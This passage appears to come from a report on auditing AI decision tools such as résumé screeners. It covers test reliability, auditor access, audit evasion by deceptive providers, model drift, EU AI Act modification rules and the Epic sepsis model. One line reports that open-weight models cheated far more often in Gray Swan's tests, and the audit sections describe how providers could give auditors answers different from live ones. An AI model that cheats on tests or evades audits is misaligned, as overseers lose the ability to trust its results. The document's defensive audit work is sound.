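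The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers estimated that these models would answer all four versions in a family correctly, four times each, only 86% of the time on average. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

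If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only some of the time. An auditor who asks each question once can't tell these two kinds of failure apart. The difference matters to a deployer because consistent failures are much easier to find and fix than occasional ones.

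Rewording the questions is as useful as repeating them. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake on the four versions of a question, it usually got only one version wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. Correct answers to three versions are therefore weak evidence that a model will answer a fourth correctly.

These percentages don't estimate error rates in office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly in trials. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which matter more for a tool that reads scanned invoices than for one that ranks typed résumés. But an employer can apply the same method to its own tool, for instance by submitting 100 borderline applications five times each and counting how many decisions change. The 500 answers would show how consistent the tool is, but because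 they cover only 100 applications, they wouldn't reduce the sampling error in the comparison between men and women as much as 400 new applicants would.

Gao and colleagues avoided most of this variation by switching off the models' hidden reasoning and having them always give their most likely answer in one word. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but a commercial tool that writes an assessment before it decides might behave differently.

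### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor can run all of these tests with black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones might cause a failure, and can easily miss a failure nobody thought of. An auditor who can see the model's parameters can search more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would move the output towards a failure.

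With black-box access, an auditor also can't tell which component is responsible for a result. If a bank's chatbot declines to give investment advice, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked its reply. A model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. An auditor can't rely on the model's explanation of a decision, because it often doesn't match how the model reached that decision.

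Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for signs of pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal signals distinguish users who say they are conservative from those who say they are liberal. If they don't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to that political difference. Access to documents also helps, because an auditor who has seen the developer's test results can concentrate on what the developer did not test.

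Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The same training data and methods can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model to learn what it does, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Black-box tests also cost less, put fewer trade secrets at risk, and still work when the developer changes the model's design, so auditors can use one standard test on many products. But Cen and Alur accept that these tests can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, both of which may matter in court. They still disagree with Casper and colleagues, mainly about how often the benefits of access beyond black-box outweigh its drawbacks.

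Giving auditors deeper access to a model creates a risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could analyse a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it, or work in a secure room at the developer's premises, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to make an interface both secure and flexible enough.

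Later research on hiring shows more specifically what wider access adds. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined instructions that tell a model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had suggested that such instructions could eliminate bias in simple tests, but the instructions failed when the tests included realistic details about the job. Karvonen and Marks then found and neutralised the patterns inside the models that correspond to race and gender. This reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every scenario, and typically below 1%, while largely preserving performance.

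This study supports both sides of the debate, because more realistic black-box tests were enough to expose the failure, but the more reliable repair required access to the model's internals. An employer that only needs to decide whether to buy a tool may therefore manage with good black-box tests. A provider that has to fix the tool also needs access to the internals, which it might not have if it rents the underlying model from another company.

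### Is the tested system the one in use?

Even a large, well-designed test is of little use to applicants if a different system makes the decisions about them. An auditor might innocently test a tool at its default settings when the employer has changed them, or test the model without the filters around it. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 67.6% of families at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at a low one. A deployer that chose the low setting because it was cheaper would have a much less reliable product under the same name.

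The mismatch can also be deliberate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta removed the scam advertisements in Japan that regulators' searches would find, without systematically filtering out such advertisements.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how little a set of checked decisions guarantees by itself. They consider a fixed list of people from two groups. The auditor checks B decisions, and the system in use has to agree with those but can differ on all the others. Let N be the number of decisions that would widen the gap between the groups' approval rates if they changed, which means rejections in the favoured group and approvals in the other. Let s be the size of the larger group. Even if the auditor checks the most useful cases, the gap can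 grow by at least:

> (N − B) / s

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the tool approves 500 in each. N is 500 rejections plus 500 approvals, or 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 decisions, the gap can grow by (1,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points. Checking another 200 would reduce that increase only to 60 points.

The earlier calculation also used 200 cases, 100 people from each group, but its margin of error was only 14 points because it assumed that the cases were a random sample and that the same system decided all the others. The 80-point figure assumes nothing about the other decisions.

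The formula describes a worst case, in which a company wants the widest possible gap, has unlimited computing power and can use any model that matches the checked decisions. Ordinary firms have no reason to want this, and real models are less flexible. When Verma and colleagues tested common types of model on data about students, borrowers and criminal defendants, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. Checking more cases reduced the growth but did not eliminate it. The 80 points are therefore not a forecast for any real tool, but they do suggest that an auditor with a limited budget should spend some of it on linking the test to the live system before adding more cases.

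### Linking the test to the live system

The most direct way is to sample decisions that the live system has already made. If the auditor picks 100 men and 100 women at random from the employer's records of these decisions, the margin of 14 points applies again. The auditor should also compare some of the records with the letters or emails that applicants received, in case the records are wrong. This method requires access to personal data. Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so the auditor may also want to send some paired applications through the ordinary website, though this would take up some of the recruiters' time.

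Logs let an auditor check whether decisions made months ago came from the audited version of the tool, as long as they record the tool's settings as well as its version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which repeated an audit of investment decisions over 13 months, recommends recording the model's version with every response. The auditor can then rerun old cases on the audited version. Suppose 24 of 200 decisions differ from the log. If about 24 decisions also change when the auditor runs the audited version twice on the same cases, there is no sign of a mismatch. If only four change, the auditor should ask what was running at the time.

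Storing all this creates a privacy risk and costs money. The firm also writes its own logs, and an employer can't record a rented model's version unless the provider discloses it.

Auditors can also bring their own data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has collected cases with known right answers. If a system's answers during the audit look fair but disagree too often with the known ones, the auditor has reason to suspect that users get different answers from those given in the audit. The paper proves that this check gives no protection if the company knows the auditor's data, so the dataset can't be public. Collecting private data is expensive, and the auditor has to choose a threshold for suspicious disagreement that avoids accusing honest firms. The method is better suited to content moderation, where a post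 may clearly comply with the rules, than to hiring, where experts may disagree about who belongs on a shortlist.

In the audit that Godinot and colleagues propose, the provider has to process many more cases than the auditor needs. The auditor retrieves only the answers it needs, using a cryptographic technique that hides from the provider which ones these are. Some of the cases are checks whose correct output the auditor already knows, for example from using the public service as an ordinary customer.

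Hiding the test cases from the provider matters because a few false answers can change the result of an ordinary audit. With 400 cases divided equally between two groups, two false answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. Twenty check cases would have only about a 10% chance of exposing those answers, even if the provider couldn't tell which cases were checks. If 40 of the 400 answers were false, the chance would be 88%. Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider that doesn't know which cases count has to falsify substantially more answers to hide the same gap, which makes detection more likely.

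The provider has to process more cases than the audit uses, and a regulator may have to compel it to take part. Godinot and colleagues say the extra computing is modest, though it could be a noticeable expense for a firm that pays for every call to a language model. They also discuss cryptographic proofs and secure hardware. The proofs can confirm facts about a model without revealing it but may require far more computing, and secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer. An employer with one résumé tool would probably do better with good logs and a random sample of live decisions. A regulator has a stronger reason to use hidden test cases if it suspects a large lender of giving it different answers than it gives customers.

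## How long does an audit result stay true?

Even an audit of the live system describes it only as it was on the day of the test. The results may no longer hold after drift, which is a change in the model, its inputs or the world. New York's Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, and a résumé tool can drift in that time.

| What changes | Who changes it | Example for the résumé tool |
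|---|---|---|
| How the same model runs | The provider | The developer of the underlying language model adds a new safety filter |
| Which model answers | The provider | The vendor moves the tool to a newer language model |
| The prompts, data or settings | The deployer | The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off |
| The applicants or the job | Nobody in particular | A nearby factory closes and hundreds of experienced workers apply |

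Facchini uses the term "version drift" when the provider runs the same model differently, and "product drift" when it replaces or removes the model. The employer knows when it changes its own cut-off, but it may never hear about a change by the provider. (An employer can also put an unchanged tool to a new use, which is a separate problem.)

### One model, a year apart

In 2023 it was unclear when and how OpenAI updated its models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about chance level, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. A newer version can therefore be worse at a particular job, even if it is better overall.

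Similar changes can happen under a single model name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through its programming interface, using the same 14 prompts and model name as a test about two months earlier. ChatGPT-5's balance between helpful and harmful behaviour had reversed, while ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same both times. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the provider can point the ChatGPT-5 name at updated versions, so the two tests may have reached different models.

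Facchini made a longer comparison, which included a model name that is supposed to stay fixed. Facchini gave each model a short start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, and asked it whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins, and the universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and three less prestigious ones in the same countries. A model judged each of the 216 combinations 25 times, making 5,400 decisions per run. Facchini tested models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in all.

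Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its name a year later. Facchini requested the same dated version and sent it identical text both times.

The study measures each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual amounts vary. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from the elite universities €16,950 more on average than the others. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. A year later the difference was €12,966 and d was 0.37. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

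Other effects changed as well. In 2025 founders with French names received more than those with White American names (d = 0.30), but this advantage was gone in 2026. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79%. Facchini tested nine such effects jointly and found a significant change (p = 0.005), meaning that differences this large would appear about five times in 1,000 if nothing had changed.

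This is fairly strong evidence that the overall pattern changed, but it doesn't establish which effects did. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, so researchers apply a stricter threshold to each. Facchini also checked whether the results held across names, because thousands of answers about 36 names are only weak evidence of how the model treats other names. No single effect remained statistically significant after both precautions. For the fall in the elite-university premium, p was 0.084 before the correction for multiple tests and 0.585 after it. But the test across names could easily have missed a real change of this size. Even before the correction, a change in d had to be at least 0.18 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the observed change was 0.10.

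The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Facchini also didn't log which model answered in the first round, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 produced the 2025 answers is that the program requested that model. Facchini chose the hypotheses about change after collecting both rounds, which makes the result less convincing than a successful prediction would be.

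The October round, five weeks after the second, gives some idea of how much GPT-4.1's results ordinarily vary. The elite-university premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September, and none of the nine effects had detectably changed. For four of them, including this premium, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For three others, the two changes were similar, so the yearly changes could be ordinary variation.

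### Does a finding carry over to the next model?

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available by the same route, so Facchini tested their successors, along with a newer OpenAI model and one from Anthropic. The table gives d for the elite-university premium.

| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, old model | 0.47 (GPT-4.1) | 0.37 (GPT-4.1) | 0.38 (GPT-4.1) |
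| OpenAI, new model | not tested | 0.34 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.17 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | 0.42 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.41 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 0.61 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (V3.1) | 0.77 (V4 Pro) | 0.84 (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (Large 2411) | 0.51 (Large 2512) | 0.57 (Large 2512) |
| Anthropic | not tested | 0.71 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 0.88 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

All 16 runs favoured founders from elite universities. In October Facchini also tried pitches for five other kinds of business, and the premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. It was statistically clear in 33, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A bias can therefore keep the same direction across models while its size changes, and Facchini suggests auditing successive models from a provider for this reason. The consistent direction could support a general warning that such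 models favour elite degrees, but not a claim that a tool's impact ratio is above 0.8, which depends on the size of the gap. Facchini doesn't argue that the premium is unfair, since a preference for elite degrees might be economically justified.

For all four providers, the overall pattern of effects differed between the old and new models. Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day but the other providers' models a year apart, so the time between tests may explain part of the difference for those three.

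Between DeepSeek's old model and its new one, the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would report a large improvement and miss the wider gap in who was funded.

The choice of measure matters for Mistral too. Its gap in euros went from €24,084 to €19,691, a change that could be chance, but its d more than doubled because the amounts became less varied, with the standard deviation falling from €106,000 to €39,000. An auditor who compares d across models should also report the gap in euros, because a rise in d can look like a stronger bias even when that gap hasn't grown.

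The premiums of two models also changed noticeably within five weeks. Claude's rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol's halved, but only Claude's change passed the strict test. GPT-5.6 Sol's d had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of its September run, so Facchini attributes the later change to instability rather than drift. The study reran each model only once, so it can't establish how much any model's results normally vary.

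### How much warning do providers give?

In October 2026 Facchini also read the public documentation, policies and terms of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes, and every company reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. Promises of notice appeared in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time. For example, Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice before it retires a model is not in its commercial terms.

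For models on general release, the stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the policy with what happened, the notice fell short. Mistral's policy was six months, but it gave three for Large 2411. OpenAI also had a six-month policy, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. Because of these cases, a deployer can't be confident of getting the stated notice, though two cases are too few to show how often providers miss their own deadlines.

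Providers can also make changes without shutting a model down. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, so a deployer that missed the announcement could go on citing an audit of the older model. Changes to how a provider runs the same model are even harder to date. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year, which can change the same model's output, but the documentation doesn't give the dates.

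Facchini coded the documents alone, with help from a language model. Private contracts with large customers may contain better terms, but an employer that buys a résumé tool usually has no contract with the language model's developer. The employer could ask the vendor what notice the vendor receives from the developer.

### When the deployer or the applicants change

Deployers can also invalidate an audit through their own changes. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that periodically retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the tool's accuracy for different groups may shift slightly each time. The retailer might also adjust the scoring weights or the shortlist cut-off on a settings page, without changing any code.

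A change in one system can also disrupt another that hasn't changed. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. If the first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, the scores become more accurate for elderly people, but the alarm system now receives scores it wasn't designed for. An employer that uses a fixed cut-off of 70 has the same problem if the vendor rescales the scores.

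The population can change even if the software does not. Lenders often watch for this with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of people in each category at the time of the audit with the share now:

> PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose half of a bank's applicants applied online and half in a branch at the time of the audit, and now 70% apply online and 30% in a branch. The online category adds 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.067, where ln is the natural logarithm. The branch category adds −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.102, for a total of about 0.17. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives a common rule of thumb: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

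A PSI of 0.17 shows that the mix of applicants has shifted somewhat, but it doesn't show whether the bank's decisions have become worse. That depends on how well the model works for each category of applicant.

| Error rate online | Error rate in branches | Overall at 50/50 | Overall at 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| 15% | 5% | 10% | 12% |

The PSI is 0.17 in every row, whether decisions have stayed the same, improved or become worse. It can also be zero while the model's predictions get worse, for example if a recession makes every kind of borrower more likely to default but the mix of applicants stays the same. The bank would have to compare predictions with actual defaults to find out, which takes time.

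The thresholds are also crude. In one simulated example in *A proposed simulation technique*, the average PSI was above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated datasets had a PSI below 0.25. A bank could miss a substantial change because of which applicants it happened to get. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small category can dominate the total. If a category shrinks from 5% of applicants to 0.1%, it alone adds 0.19 to the PSI, more than the whole shift from 50/50 to 70/30. That paper proposes calculating a margin of error for the index so that the bank can judge whether a change is larger than chance would produce.

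With a large enough sample, however, even a trivial change is statistically significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes testing instead whether the change exceeds a size that the user has chosen in advance. An auditor would naturally choose the smallest change that could alter the audit's conclusion.

An employer could use the PSI for applicants' years of experience or the kinds of job they apply for. It works less well for résumé text, because someone has to choose the categories first. A high value is a reason to repeat the audit on recent applications.

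### When does EU law require a new assessment?

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", but not after a routine update (European Commission, *Article 43*). *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes the Act's definition, which covers changes to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. The duties for hiring and credit systems don't apply until December 2027.

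For systems that keep learning in use, however, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how much to include in the first assessment. The more changes they anticipate in it, the fewer will trigger a new assessment. Providers of hiring tools assess themselves, so the same firm describes the planned changes and judges whether an update is among them.

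In Schnurr's retailer example, the provider had assessed the hiring tool for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, this is likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear what the law requires if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on recent applications or lowers the cut-off, or if the vendor swaps in a newer language model that significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

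Schnurr thinks routine updates should generally not require a new assessment, because otherwise firms might avoid improving their systems. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies that would benefit from this approach, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. But Schnurr also addresses the approach's main weakness by suggesting that regulators could require a periodic check of whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. If five updates each lower a tool's impact ratio by 0.02, the ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.78, though perhaps none of the five would have attracted attention alone.

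A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties, so it has a reason to describe its changes as minor. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer might adjust a model through prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that it hadn't really changed the system, even if the effect was the same as retraining. An auditor should therefore compare the system's behaviour before and after any change, even one the firm calls minor.

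The Act contains few rules about warning others of changes. Schnurr finds no direct duty for a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and Facchini finds no notice period for changes to the model behind a high-risk system. But the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to demand notice of model changes.

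Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the duties begin for hiring tools. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions providers can already use, such as whether each relevant change counts as a substantial modification and how monitoring results lead to corrective action.

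*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticises the Act for not stating how long a conformity assessment remains valid or with what confidence. It proposes that every claim of compliance should have a confidence level and an expiry date, and that any change to the system's recorded configuration should count as a substantial modification. This would be much clearer than the present test but expensive, since a tool with 14 updates a year could need 14 new assessments, most of them for changes that don't affect applicants.

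### Which remedies work?

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Annual re-audit | Finds lasting changes from any cause | The result may be out of date for most of the year |
| Re-audit after a change | Links the audit to the version in use | Misses changes that nobody announces |
| Continuous testing | Can detect a silent change within days | Fixed test cases don't reflect new kinds of applicant |
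| Pinned version | Delays a change of model | The provider can still alter how it runs the model, or retire it |
| Version record in each response | Shows which model made a decision | The same label can cover different behaviour |
| Self-hosted model | The firm decides when the model changes | The firm's own settings and its applicants can still change |

An annual re-audit is simple to require and to check. But if the model changes at a random time between two audits, the employer will use the changed model for six months, on average, before anyone tests it.

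Re-auditing after each change is better in principle, and Facchini recommends treating a retirement notice or a redirect as a trigger. But the notice may be shorter than the audit. Together AI's stated notice for its standard service was only two to three weeks. If an audit takes six weeks and the deployer gets two weeks' notice, the deployer has to either stop using the tool for four weeks or use an unaudited model. Auditing every small update would also waste money, so the deployer needs a cheap way to decide which updates need an audit.

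Continuous testing can help detect whether a tool has changed since its audit. Suppose the employer runs the same 500 test résumés through the tool every week and counts how many decisions differ from those at the time of the audit. Some will differ even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the same version gave different answers when rerun, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If the normal rate for the résumé tool is 3%, the employer should expect about 15 differences a week. An alarm set at 22 differences would go off by chance two or three times a year. One set at 27 would do so less than once in five years, but it would miss some small changes.

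An alarm shows only that decisions have changed. The employer then needs a full audit to learn whether women or older applicants are worse off. The employer should also sample recent live decisions from time to time, because the 500 test résumés stay the same while real applicants change.

Pinning means requesting one dated version of a model rather than a general name that the provider redirects to newer models. Facchini found that four of the six firms offered this, but only Anthropic promised without restrictions that the model itself would not change. That promise did not cover its infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. GPT-4.1's pattern of effects changed even though it was a pinned version. Pinning is worth doing because it prevents the most obvious kind of change, but repeat tests are still necessary.

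A version record in each response would reveal a replacement like Google's, as long as the provider reported the model that actually answered. It would not have revealed the change in Claude, which returned the same label in September and October, so Facchini also wants a "fingerprint" with each response. Deployers also need their own records. An employer that rewrites its prompt in the same week that the vendor updates the model can separate the two effects only if it has kept the old prompt and can run it again.

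A firm can avoid most of the dependence on providers by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. No outsider can then change or retire the model, so an audit can remain valid as long as the firm doesn't change the system and its applicants stay similar. Few employers have the staff to do this, though a résumé tool's vendor might. Easier auditing is also a poor reason to choose a model that behaves badly, and models with downloadable weights may behave worse than others. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, all those with downloadable weights cheated far more often than the best model.

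An employer that rents its tool could ask the vendor to commit by contract to announcing each model change and keeping the old version running until the employer has tested the new one. The vendor can promise to keep the old version running only for as long as the model's developer makes it available.

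## What happens when a system is used outside the purpose it was audited for?

The auditor of the résumé tool tested version 4.2 on applications for entry-level warehouse and shop jobs. Suppose the employer then starts using the same version to rank accountants. The impact ratio of 0.88 is still correct for warehouse and shop jobs, but nobody knows the ratio for accountants.

Less obvious differences matter too. The tool's intended purpose includes a recruiter who reads each ranking before rejecting anyone, but a busy shop manager might reject everyone near the bottom of the list. An employer that sets a much stricter cut-off than the auditor did may get a different ratio. If the employer connects the tool to its email system, a mistake that a recruiter might have caught goes straight to the applicant.

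*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) treats this as a question of external validity, which requires a connection between the setting where the system was tested and the setting where it is used. Someone has to argue for that connection, because a larger test in the original setting doesn't establish it. Testing a hiring system on another 10,000 warehouse applications would narrow the margin of error for warehouse jobs, but it wouldn't show how the system performs for accounting jobs.

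### The same detector with less fraud to find

Suppose an insurer's fraud detector catches 80% of fraudulent claims and clears 90% of honest ones. The auditor tested it on claims staff had already flagged as suspicious, of which 20% were fraudulent. The insurer then runs it on all its claims, of which 2% are fraudulent.

| Per 10,000 claims | 20% fraudulent | 2% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 1,600 of 2,000 | 160 of 200 |
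| Honest claims flagged by mistake | 800 of 8,000 | 980 of 9,800 |
| All alarms | 2,400 | 1,140 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |

If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, the share of alarms that are right is:

> 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

The detector's error rates haven't changed, but it now checks far fewer fraudulent claims and slightly more honest ones. About six in seven of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, so investigators who expect two alarms in three to be right will treat many honest customers as suspects. For 67% of its alarms to be right again, the detector would have to clear 99.2% of honest claims.

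However, the insurer can rely more on the detector when it clears a claim. In the audit, 400 of the 7,600 cleared claims were fraudulent, or about 5%. When the detector is used on all claims, 40 of the 8,860 it clears are fraudulent, or less than 0.5%. The change therefore helps an insurer that uses the detector to pay simple claims quickly and hurts one that uses it to accuse people.

An auditor can help by reporting the 80% and the 90% separately, so that each buyer can redo the calculation using the share of its own claims that are fraudulent. But both rates may also change when the detector is used on ordinary claims. Honest claims that staff found suspicious probably look more like fraud than ordinary honest claims do, so the detector might clear more than 90% of the ordinary ones. It might also catch less than 80% of the frauds that nobody had suspected. The insurer can find out only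 by testing the detector on ordinary claims.

### Epic's sepsis model

One of the best-measured examples comes from hospitals. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021.

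The study covered 27,697 adults and their 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7% of hospitalisations. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

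When set to alert at scores of 6 or higher, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 cases of sepsis, 67% of all cases.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because the two analyses differed on what the model was supposed to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Singh thought Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A hospital that bought the model as an early warning was therefore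 relying on a test of how well it matched clinicians' own recognition of sepsis.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults supports this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspected sepsis.

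Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

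The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than 67% of cases. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is a better point in Epic's favour. But that is one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert, and staff who have to investigate the other 37 may stop paying attention. Epic's point about tuning also implies that a hospital can't rely on the vendor's figures without doing some work of its own.

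*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The insurance example assumed that the detector's two rates stayed fixed, so more fraud meant more reliable alarms. But the sepsis model itself was worse at telling who had sepsis at hospitals with sicker patients.

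Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), including Singh and Andrew Wong from the 2021 study, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version beat the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84, and this time Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 roughly matched the results.

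| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital still can't copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers had to exclude the 30% of Michigan's sepsis encounters that fell into this gap. All four hospital systems had tuned the model first, so the study doesn't show how well it works for a hospital that skips this step. Wong and colleagues also didn't measure whether the model saves lives.

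According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### An academic detector sold for marketing copy

The Workado case involves a similar mismatch in an ordinary business. Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) alleges that Workado advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and aimed it mainly at marketers and other writers. According to the allegations, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, to detect machine-written academic text, and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

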